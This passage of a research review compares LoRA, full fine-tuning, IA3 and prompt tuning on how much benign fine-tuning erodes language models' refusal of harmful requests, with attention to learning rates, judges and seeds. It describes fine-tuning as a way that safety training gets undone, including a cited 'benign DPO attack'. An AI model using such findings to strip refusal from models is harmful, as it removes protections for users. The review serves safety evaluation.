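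The two methods' accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other on every dataset, closer than in the Samsum experiment, and the LoRA model gave more harmful answers each time. This appears to be the best evidence that LoRA is less safe when both methods have learned the task equally well. The researchers trained LoRA fairly hard, with rank-16 adapters on all linear layers, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and three epochs. With PIQA's 16,100 examples and a batch size of 16, that is about 3,000 steps, 15 times as many as in the runs by Cao and colleagues.

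However, they give no settings for full fine-tuning. A low learning rate or a short run could have made full fine-tuning look safe here, as a low learning rate may have helped LoRA on Samsum. The equal accuracies don't rule this out, because a model can reach its best accuracy on such questions long before training ends.

Another table in the same paper gives different harmful rates for LoRA on these four datasets, though the model and collection of prompts are the same and the accuracies are nearly the same. The rate is 41.7% instead of 8.6% for ARC, and 9.7% instead of 18.6% for BoolQ. Aliev and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. LoRA has the higher rate on all four datasets whichever table one uses, but the size of the gap changes. With the second table's figures, it grows from 1.3 points to 34.4 on ARC and shrinks from 9.7 to 0.8 on BoolQ.

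The training data raise a further doubt, because they teach a model to answer with a letter or a word, and a classifier can flag such fragments as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this problem mostly in Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, average harmfulness after five epochs of LoRA on four such measurable tasks was close to its starting value. Aliev and colleagues do not report checking whether the answers made sense, so some of their harmful answers may be misjudged fragments. This would bias the comparison only if one method produced more such fragments than the other, which is possible but untested.

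*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-tie between parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning. The researchers collected safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained smaller models to imitate them. These data were meant to improve safety, so they do not count as benign in the sense used here. GPT-4o then labeled the models' answers to a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts as safe, unsafe or invalid, which kept incoherent text out of the unsafe category.

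The training backfired, raising the share of prompts to which Google's Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and 19.8% with full fine-tuning. The learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, the same as in the study by Cao and colleagues. The 21.6% comes from one representative LoRA run. Over several seeds, LoRA averaged 19.73% (standard deviation 1.10 points), almost the same as the single full fine-tuning result.

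Zhang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only to check whether LoRA was causing the problem, and the result suggests it wasn't. They attribute much of the problem to the data. A judge model classified about a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline, meaning that they were safe but discussed a sensitive subject in some detail. With these removed, LoRA training raised Gemma's unsafe rate to only 11.96% and made Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B safer than before. Removing the borderline responses thus made a much larger difference than switching methods. Zhang and colleagues did not publish results for full fine-tuning without those responses, or compare how well models trained with each method had learned to imitate o1-mini.

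LoRA also did worse in preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B lost more of its refusal behavior with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### The comparisons side by side

Of the studies here, only those by Luo and colleagues and by Aliev and colleagues report task performance for both methods, and they found opposite results. Luo and colleagues used a low learning rate for LoRA, and the full fine-tuning settings in the study by Aliev and colleagues are unknown. Each flaw could have produced that study's result, so it is still unclear whether LoRA is safer for the same amount of learning.

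On the practical question, the study by Cao and colleagues deserves the most weight because it used three seeds, two models, two judges and equal numbers of steps. Kim and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. But LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly tied on Gemma at the same two learning rates, so these rates do not guarantee an advantage for LoRA. Gemma is a much smaller model, its training data were refusals, and its adapters covered all layers instead of only the attention matrices. Any of these differences could explain why the advantage disappeared.

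The table covers the comparisons in which models were trained directly on example answers. The tests and judges differ, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. The percentages for Cao and colleagues are averages over three datasets and three seeds.

| Comparison | Model and data | LoRA settings | Full fine-tuning settings | Harmful answers: before; LoRA; full | Task performance matched? |
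|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat; Alpaca | Rate 10⁻⁴, batch size 16, one epoch | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 128, one epoch | 0.3%; 25.2%; 16.1% | Not reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat; Samsum | Rank 128, rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 128, one epoch | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 128, one epoch | 1.2%; 2.4%; 5.5% | Nearly (ROUGE-1 of 50.3 and 51.4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B; safe responses to harmful prompts | Rank 16, all layers, rate 2 × 10⁻⁴, two epochs | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0%; 21.6%; 19.8% | Not reported |
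| Aliev and colleagues | Llama-3-8B; four question-answering sets | Rank 16, all linear layers, rate 2 × 10⁻⁴, batch size 16, three epochs | Not reported | 4.0%; 21.8%; 14.6% | Yes (accuracy of 85.8% and 85.7%) |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca | Rank 16, attention only, rate 2 × 10⁻⁴, batch size 8, 200 steps | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 8, 200 steps | 0.7%; 43.7%; 75.6% | Not reported |
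| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B; Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca | Rank 16, attention only, rate 2 × 10⁻⁴, batch size 8, 200 steps | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 8, 200 steps | 3.1%; 27.4%; 52.0% | Not reported |

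## Is the difference due to the method or to how hard the model was trained?

At least part of the difference comes from how hard researchers train the model. On one test, Kim and colleagues removed about 90% of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA by changing only the settings for full fine-tuning. But models trained with LoRA also tend to lose less general knowledge than fully fine-tuned models, in some experiments even when both have learned the new task equally well. None of the comparisons described so far tuned each method separately and then measured refusal when both had learned the task equally well, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from LoRA itself.

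### Why equal learning rates are not equal training

LoRA's learning rate applies to the matrices A and B, and the model's weights change only through their product. The learning rate's effect on the weights is easiest to calculate for the first training step.

Let η be the learning rate. Let G be the gradient, a matrix with the same shape as W whose entries give how fast the loss (the quantity that training minimises) would rise if each weight increased. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, full fine-tuning changes the weights by

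−ηG

A LoRA model uses W + sBA, where s is the scaling factor α/r. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is sGAᵀ and the gradient for A is sBᵀG, where ᵀ marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero, and A stays where it is. B moves from zero to −ηsGAᵀ. Multiplying this by A, and by s once more, gives the change in the model's weights:

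−ηs²G(AᵀA)

This step differs from the full fine-tuning step because s² changes its size and AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient along the r random directions in the rows of A.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 16 and α = 32, s = 2. If the entries of A start with a variance of 1/4096, a common choice, AᵀA is on average 16/4096, or 1/256, times the identity matrix. Multiplying by s² = 4 gives 1/64, so at the same learning rate, LoRA's first step reduces the loss by only about 1/64 as much as full fine-tuning's.

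In practice nearly everyone trains with AdamW, which rescales each gradient so that every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. The update sizes are therefore different, but LoRA still moves the weights less at first. In the first step, each weight moves by about η under full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, each entry of B moves by about η, which moves a typical weight in the example above by η/8. The gap narrows later, because changes to A have more effect as B grows.

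### How much higher LoRA's learning rate should be

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, searched for the best learning rate for each method and found that LoRA's was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The broadest measurement is in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company's researchers trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, at many learning rates. LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, and the ratio didn't depend on the model's width. For runs of under about 100 steps, they suggest a factor of about 15, though only on anecdotal evidence.

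Thinking Machines couldn't explain why the best learning rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Its theoretical estimate of the ratio was the model's width divided by 2α, which gives 64 for a width of 4096 and α = 32. The company's documentation, *LoRA Primer*, warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

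By this standard, the tenfold gap in learning rates in the study by Cao and colleagues was reasonable, while the equal rates that Luo and colleagues used for a run of about 115 steps probably left LoRA undertrained. Equal batch sizes can also be unfair to LoRA, because in some of Thinking Machines' experiments, large batches hurt its learning more than they hurt full fine-tuning, regardless of LoRA's rank.

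The factor of ten also depends on the adapter's starting values. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, started B with random values and A with zeros, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and set s to 1. LoRA's best learning rate for Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu 3 then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. With the usual starting values and s = 1/r, LoRA's best rate was more than ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

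The first-step calculation makes this plausible. With the starting values reversed, the first plain gradient step is −ηs²(BBᵀ)G. Chen and colleagues assume a variance for B that makes BBᵀ equal the identity matrix on average, so with s = 1 the average step is −ηG, the same as in full fine-tuning. Their theory, however, covers training with Adam, which they simplify to a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. Readers therefore can't tell how hard a model was trained if a paper gives LoRA's learning rate without the scaling factor and starting values.

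#### When the tenfold rule is not enough

The 400-million-parameter prompt-safety classifier from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows that problems can arise even with a tenfold gap. The researchers used 15 seeds for each method and decided in advance to call the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 points of zero.

The researchers first used common learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so the result was inconclusive. They then tried six rates for each method on validation data kept separate from the final test. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, which preserved the tenfold gap. At the original rates, LoRA's validation accuracy had been 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning's had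 been only 0.2 points below. When they repeated the test with the better rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, and the methods counted as equivalent.

The adapters in this experiment had a scaling factor of 16, compared with 2 in the study by Cao and colleagues. The same LoRA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ may therefore have been much too high for the classifier but not too high for their chat models.

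The experiment measured classification accuracy, not loss of refusal, but it shows that the learning rate alone can cause a 2-point difference between the methods. Similarly, *Learning Rate Matters*, a 2026 re-evaluation of nine improved versions of LoRA, reports that researchers often demonstrated the improvements with fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

### Does LoRA forget less because it learns less?

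If LoRA trains a model less, it may preserve refusal for that reason alone, and stopping full fine-tuning early might have the same effect. Biderman and colleagues studied the same issue for general knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B, a model without safety training, on programming and mathematics, using the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

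When trained on programming instructions, models using LoRA at the usual ranks learned less than fully fine-tuned models. After four epochs, LoRA solved 35.8% of the test problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. LoRA also forgot less, scoring 50.9% on the general tests at rank 64, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning. At rank 64, LoRA may have forgotten less entirely because it learned less.

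But at rank 256, LoRA solved 49.8% of the programming problems, as many as full fine-tuning, and still forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also trained both methods on Tülu 2, a mixture of general instructions that resembles Alpaca more than the other datasets do. Even at low ranks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on tests of conversation, mathematics and knowledge, and after six epochs it had forgotten less.

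Later research partly supports both explanations. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still lost less of its original ability to model language. But in the paper's tests on RoBERTa, a small older model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the high end of the learning rates tested, so the method alone can't guarantee an advantage.

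*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found the same trade-off within LoRA. With ordinary LoRA, the model lost a substantial part of its earlier skills. A penalty on moving away from the original model reduced this loss by about four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when the adapters covered all layers, had enough capacity and used a well-chosen learning rate. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Cao and colleagues attached adapters only to those matrices, so their LoRA models may well have learned less than their fully fine-tuned ones.

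It's also uncertain how far results about general knowledge apply to refusal. Cao and colleagues found that a model could lose much of its refusal behaviour within 200 training steps, whereas the forgetting experiments ran for up to 16 epochs on far more data. LoRA could therefore protect knowledge over a long training run but fail to prevent an early loss of refusal.

### What better settings do for full fine-tuning

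Kim and colleagues tested refusal directly. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly, starting with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8, and then varied the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs.

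The original settings produced an attack success rate of 15.96% on AdvBench, meaning that 83 of the 520 requests got answers without a refusal phrase. The best settings tested reduced this to 4.62%, or 24 answers, and the model's MT-Bench score for conversation rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, tuning the settings reduced the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

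They also trained a LoRA model on Dolly. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to three sets of harmful prompts, one of which (WildJailbreak) consists of jailbreaks. The last column is a score for answering harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Llama-2-7b-Chat trained on Dolly | AdvBench | SafetyInstruct | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, original settings | 15.96 | 8.6 | 57.50 | 80.48 |
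| Full fine-tuning, best settings | 4.62 | 5.0 | 48.85 | 74.76 |
| Full fine-tuning with weight averaging | 2.50 | 3.9 | 37.25 | 80.00 |
| LoRA | 3.72 | 4.7 | 44.40 | 73.33 |

Full fine-tuning was 12.2 points worse than LoRA on AdvBench with the original settings, but only 0.9 points worse with the best settings. On WildJailbreak, the best settings closed about two thirds of the gap. Most of LoRA's advantage in refusal over the original full fine-tuning run could therefore come from a poor choice of settings for that run.

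Full fine-tuning with weight averaging did better than LoRA in every column. This method keeps a running average of the weights, starting from the aligned model, which prevents sudden large changes. Every weight can still change, so freezing weights isn't the only way to preserve refusal.

Kim and colleagues think the loss of safety depends on how far a model's weights move from those of the aligned model. They found that models whose weights had changed more tended to have higher attack success rates. They also added random noise to a model's weights without training it. As they increased the noise, refusal disappeared while general performance declined only slowly. This suggests that refusal is fragile in general, and that a method that makes smaller changes would preserve more of it.

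The researchers don't give LoRA's rank or learning rate, so it's unclear whether LoRA was well tuned or simply trained very little. They also don't describe a separate set of harmful prompts for choosing the best settings. If they chose the settings by their AdvBench results, the 4.62% figure would be somewhat optimistic. Both the tuned model and the LoRA model scored lower on harmless prompts than the original fine-tuned model, so they may have become more cautious in general, which would reduce harmful answers but also make them less useful.

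Better settings also lowered the rate for other models. On AdvBench, it fell from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Microsoft's Phi-3, again after full fine-tuning on Dolly. These reductions are at least as large as most of the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the direct comparisons.

### More training does not always mean more harm

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm did not simply increase with training, which makes it harder to correct for a difference in how much each method had learned. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ and Science10k, a set of science questions with worked reasoning. They trained each model on each dataset using LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, with adapters either on the query and value matrices in the attention blocks or on all linear layers,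 for a total of 80 runs of five epochs each.

On the four datasets with checkable answers, the share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy usually kept improving. By the end of training, both 8B models were about as safe on average as before. Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful answers to 27% of the test prompts before training, became safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up more harmful on average.

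A model can learn a lot and lose little safety. The most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K solved 68.5% of the problems, up from 45.9%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. After training on Science10k, the model's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1% and its rate of harmful answers fell to 3.6%. Learning less may still help a model keep refusing harmful requests when it is trained on instruction data such as Alpaca.

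This pattern also makes it risky to compare methods after a fixed number of epochs. If one method learns faster, its harm may already be falling when the slower method's harm peaks. The slower method would then look less safe, even if both followed the same path.

Some of the measured harm wasn't real, because Llama Guard wrongly marked some single-letter answers as unsafe. This probably explains part of the rise in Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful answers, which went from 6.8% to 35.8% of the test prompts when the model was at its most accurate after training on ARC. To detect this problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the answers' perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to another language model, in this case the older GPT-2. Versions of Qwen3-4B whose answers had higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates.

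Readers can't tell from the published figures whether rank or the choice of modules mattered, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues averaged the safety results over the four LoRA configurations and gave only the spread around the average. They also used a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and did no full fine-tuning, so the rise and fall in harm is a finding about LoRA at that rate, and full fine-tuning may behave differently.

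### How small changes to the test affect the result

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety results vary when nothing important changes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination. They saved each model after every one of five epochs and sent each saved version 440 harmful requests.

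The random seed alone could change the result considerably. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 answers. A developer would have no reason to prefer one seed over the other.

Repeated tests of even a single model gave different scores at a sampling temperature of 0.7, where the model chooses its words partly at random. The scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. For Llama, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also increased average compliance, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have found a decrease. For Mistral, temperature had no clear effect.

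In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, compliance rose or stayed high as training continued, without the later fall that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. The two studies share several authors, but Fraser and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the later study's, so their models may not have trained long enough to reach the point where harm falls. They also measured compliance, whereas the later study mostly measured harmful content. For the smallest Llama model in the later study, compliance rose overall while harmfulness fell, so the choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement.

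Another experiment shows that the number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard training is on a model. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Dolly and Alpaca with ones Llama had written, then trained Llama on the new data with the same LoRA settings. The model complied with far fewer harmful requests than after training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it even became slightly safer after one epoch. A model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so training on them changes little. Two runs with identical settings can affect refusal very differently, depending on how far the data differ from what the model would have written.

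### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the two searches should cover different ranges but include the same number of rates. Researchers should also tune the batch size for each method and report LoRA's scaling factor, starting values and target modules. They should choose all settings by performance on validation data from the new task, because choosing by the number of harmful answers would favour whichever method had more settings tried.

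The researchers would then save each model many times during training and plot how often it complies with harmful requests against its task score. If LoRA complied less often at every score that both methods reached, the advantage would come from the method. If the two curves matched, LoRA's apparent safety would come from less training. Comparing only the final models can't distinguish between these two explanations.

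Alpaca has no standard test, but researchers could set aside some of its examples and measure the model's loss on them, which shows how well the model predicts answers it hasn't trained on. Thinking Machines used loss rather than test questions to compare how much LoRA and full fine-tuning had learned. Loss measures how well a model has learned the dataset, though a low loss doesn't prove that the model is useful.

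The number of seeds should depend on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. With the typical variation of 5 points that Cao and colleagues found, three seeds per method can reveal a 20-point gap, but reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes a dozen or more. To show that the methods are equally safe, researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as equal, as the prompt-safety study did.

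One judge should assess whether the model complied in each answer, and another should assess whether the content was harmful. People should also check a sample of answers from each method. All models should answer at the same temperature, and if it is above zero, the researchers should repeat the test several times.

Incoherent answers need their own category, because counting them as harmful makes a damaged model look dangerous and counting them as refusals makes it look safe. The researchers should report how many such answers each method produces and measure perplexity as a further check. They should also test whether the models still answer harmless requests properly, because a model that can no longer hold a conversation may give few harmful answers even if it has lost its refusal behaviour.

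## Do other parameter-efficient methods keep safety better than LoRA?

No other parameter-efficient method has clearly kept safety better than LoRA. In the largest comparison, Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference between LoRA and IA3, while P-tuning did worse than either. But they used the same learning rates for every method, and these rates suited LoRA better than the methods that train a prompt. They also didn't run full fine-tuning, so their results only compare parameter-efficient methods with one another.

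### Why most of the evidence is about LoRA

Researchers mostly study LoRA because developers mostly use it. Taraghi and colleagues searched the metadata of 834,963 models on Hugging Face and found 48,007 LoRA configuration files, which made up 96% of the adapter configuration files they found. Prompt tuning had 640, prefix tuning 608, P-tuning 448 and IA3 100. These counts leave out adapters that companies don't upload publicly, but a gap this large is unlikely to be misleading.

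The experiments used LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning. They left out prefix tuning because the Hugging Face software didn't support it for some of the models.

### The experiment

Taraghi and colleagues started from four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained these models on about 20,800 examples from one of two cleaned public datasets. UltraChat consists of conversations generated with ChatGPT. UltraFeedback pairs each prompt with four answers from different models, and GPT-4 scored each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

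The runs covered six settings. Most runs used ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a given answer. The others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the best-scored UltraFeedback answer over one picked at random from the other three.

| Training | Dataset | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
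| Ordinary | UltraChat | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Ordinary | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| Ordinary | UltraFeedback | 10⁻³ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 10⁻³ | 5 |

LoRA used rank 4 and α = 16, the most common values in the configuration files. The other methods used the software's default settings. Each combination was run three times, except that Gemma had no DPO runs because of a technical problem, for a total of 264 models. The analysis covers 235 of them and excludes those that failed or could no longer hold a conversation.

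Each model answered the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues once, at a temperature close to zero. The safety score is the percentage of answers labelled safe by Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the classifier that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. Taraghi and colleagues checked the scores against a second judge, GPT-4.1, but human raters did not score the answers.

The four models had very different scores before any fine-tuning.

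| Original model | Safety score | Unsafe answers, of 330 | Effect of fine-tuning, all methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.94 | 20 | No significant change |
| Gemma-7B | 92.12 | 26 | Significant decline |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.94 | 53 | No significant change |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 148 | No significant change, but very large variation |

Half of the unsafe answers from Llama (10 of 20) and Gemma (13 of 26) came from one category, tailored financial advice. A difference of a few points on this scale can therefore reflect a change in how readily a model gives financial advice rather than in how it handles requests about violence.

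### What happened to safety

Across all 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, or between eight and nine answers out of 330. This drop was not statistically significant, but the average includes some methods that raised safety and others that lowered it.

| Method | Compared with the original models | Compared with LoRA | Standard deviation of the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
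| LoRA | Safer, but just short of significance (p = 0.059) | | 6.64 |
| IA3 | Significantly safer | No significant difference | 3.08 |
| Prompt tuning | Significantly less safe | No significant difference | 4.78 |
| P-tuning | Significantly less safe | Significantly less safe | 10.88 |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that adapter-based methods (LoRA and IA3) are generally safer than prompt-based ones. The evidence is stronger for IA3, which beat both prompt-based methods, than for LoRA, which significantly beat only P-tuning. IA3 also had the most consistent results, which a developer might value because a method that is safe on average can still occasionally produce an unsafe model.

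The gains from LoRA and IA3 seem to come largely from Mistral, which became substantially safer with both. Safety stayed roughly the same on the other three models. Mistral's makers describe no safety training for it, and it gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests before fine-tuning. Its improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether a method preserves refusal, because it refused much less to begin with. Even after improving, it remained less safe than the other models. P-tuning made Mistral less safe, lowering its median score by up to 20 points.

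Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harmful request when results were combined across methods. Most of the decline came from the prompt-based methods, and Gemma was stable under LoRA and IA3. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that Gemma is more fragile because the neurons that matter for its safety lie mainly in its first and last layers, but they did not test this.

Some categories also had safety losses that the overall score does not show. P-tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. But all four methods significantly reduced refusals of requests for child abuse content. The original models averaged 98.33 in that category, and fine-tuning lowered the score by 4.91 points. With only 30 requests per category, that is about one and a half more unsafe answers per model.

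To test whether the results depended on conversational data, Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on Code-Alpaca, the set of programming tasks that Cao and colleagues also used. These models were significantly less safe than the original models. They did not differ significantly from models trained on UltraFeedback with matching settings.

### How a trained prompt can change refusals

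The prompt-based methods did worse even though they leave all of the model's weights unchanged. This is possible because a model's answer also depends on its input. System prompts and jailbreaks can both change how willing a model is to refuse, and prompt tuning searches for such an input automatically.

The effect is easiest to see in a single attention block. For each token, the block compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for every token it can see. It then averages those tokens' value vectors, giving each a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ), if we leave out a constant. Call this average o. Suppose a developer now places trained vectors in front of the text, and let p be the average that the block would compute from the trained vectors alone. The new output is

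o' = (1 − λ)o + λp

where λ is the share of the total attention weight that goes to the trained vectors. If their keys are k'ⱼ, then

λ = Σⱼ exp(q·k'ⱼ) / (Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(q·k'ⱼ))

If the trained vectors receive a fifth of the attention weight, a fifth of the output comes from them and the rest from the user's text. This share depends on the query q, so the same trained prompt can affect some requests much more than others.

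In the first layer, this mixing is the only change. Every later layer then receives different vectors than it would have without the trained prompt, so the effect can build up through the model. This happens even in prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors only at the input. By the time the model chooses its first word, the internal signal that would have led to a refusal may be weaker. Because each later word depends on the ones before it, a different opening can turn a refusal into an answer.

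As with LoRA, nothing in the training objective prevents this.

This explains how a trained prompt can weaken refusal, but not why it would weaken it more than LoRA does. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapters leave the model's existing safeguards largely untouched, while a trained prompt can bypass them. That is doubtful as a general rule, because LoRA changes the output of every matrix it adapts. In the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, prefix tuning and LoRA damaged safety by almost exactly the same amount, and LLaMA-Adapter damaged it slightly more.

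### Equal learning rates, unequal training

The two studies used very different learning rates. Qi and colleagues trained prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter at 10⁻², a hundred times their rate for LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all methods in four of their six settings, which is 500 times lower than 10⁻². Their higher rate, 10⁻³, is still ten times lower.

By a rough calculation, some methods may have trained very little. This assumes a batch size of 8, which gives about 2,600 steps per epoch, and the usual AdamW algorithm, which moves each parameter by about the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a parameter can move by at most about 0.05 in one epoch, and only if every step pushes it in the same direction. IA3's vectors start as all ones, so their entries would still lie between about 0.95 and 1.05, and the model would be nearly unchanged. At 10⁻³ for five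 epochs the limit is far higher, so IA3 could have trained properly in the two settings that used that rate.

Slow training affects trained prompts differently from LoRA and IA3. Those two methods leave the model unchanged at the start, so a model that has barely trained is still close to the aligned model. Taraghi and colleagues gave their trained prompts random starting values, so a prompt that has barely trained is still close to a string of random vectors, which the model processes before every request. Some of the harm they measured could come from these random vectors rather than from training.

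Testing the original models with an untrained random prompt would show whether training the prompt caused the drop in safety. If safety fell just as much, the training would not be the cause. Taraghi and colleagues suggest varying the prompt's starting values in future work, and note that unrelated tokens added to a chat prompt can affect safety.

LoRA was also trained at a low learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a tenth of what usually works best for it. This may help explain why LoRA hardly affected Llama here but greatly weakened refusal in a closely related Llama model in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The datasets and judges also differed, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

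#### What the utility scores can show

To check whether the models could still hold a conversation, Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate on a scale from 1 to 10 how the models answered 100 unused prompts from the training dataset. IA3 models scored significantly higher than models trained with either prompt-based method, and LoRA models scored higher than P-tuned ones. The paper reports effect sizes for these comparisons but not the average score for each method.

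The scores make it unlikely that the prompt-based methods lost more safety because they had learned the task better. But the scores don't show that LoRA and IA3 had learned it well. The original models were already good at conversation, so an adapter that changed nothing would have kept their high scores. LoRA's scores did not differ significantly from the original models' scores, so it may have learned the task without doing damage, or it may have learned little.

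The prompt-based models that lost more utility also tended to lose more safety, as one would expect if a poor prompt disrupted the model in general. Among the LoRA and IA3 models, however, greater gains in utility tended to go with lower safety. This fits the idea that adapters keep safety partly by training less, although a correlation can't prove it.

Results from a social bias test also suggest that IA3 may have trained very little. Taraghi and colleagues used 15,876 multiple-choice questions, and IA3 was the only method that caused no significant change on any of the test's measures. When they tried different placements for IA3's vectors, the changes on this test were zero to three decimal places. But IA3 did change both safety and utility significantly in the main experiment, so it must have trained to some extent in at least some settings.

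P-tuning's poor result also depends on its settings. In an additional test that varied the number of trained vectors, models with 50 and with 100 vectors scored higher on safety than before tuning, so the default setting may have been a bad choice.

### The models left out of the analysis

Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 of their 264 models. Ten had failed and produced invalid probabilities. The other 19 had lost so much utility, up to 85%, that they rated below 4 out of 10. Excluding such models is sensible because a safety score means little when the answers are incoherent.

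But the removals were uneven. At least 15 of the 18 prompt-tuned Llama models are missing, two because they failed and 13 because of low utility. The other models removed for low utility were four P-tuned Gemma models and two Mistral models. So the reported finding that Llama stayed about equally safe under all four methods is based on at most three models for prompt tuning.

The high learning rate can't explain most of these losses. Only six of the 18 prompt-tuned Llama models used it, so at least nine of the missing models were trained at the low rate. A low rate normally protects a model from being ruined by training, so these failures support the suspicion that the random starting prompt was the problem.

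The cut-off also removed only the worst cases. A model whose rating had fallen from 8 to 5 could have stayed in the analysis, and a judge may mislabel some of its less coherent answers. The prompt-based methods produced most of the broken models, so they probably produced most of the partly broken ones too.

The missing models also make it harder to assess the conclusion that learning rate and number of epochs hardly matter for safety. This conclusion contradicts the large effects that Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found for full fine-tuning. The comparison of the two learning rates had at most 28 matched pairs, and most of the outright failures occurred at the higher rate. The pairs also mixed all four methods, so if a higher rate harmed refusal under LoRA but improved a random prompt, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

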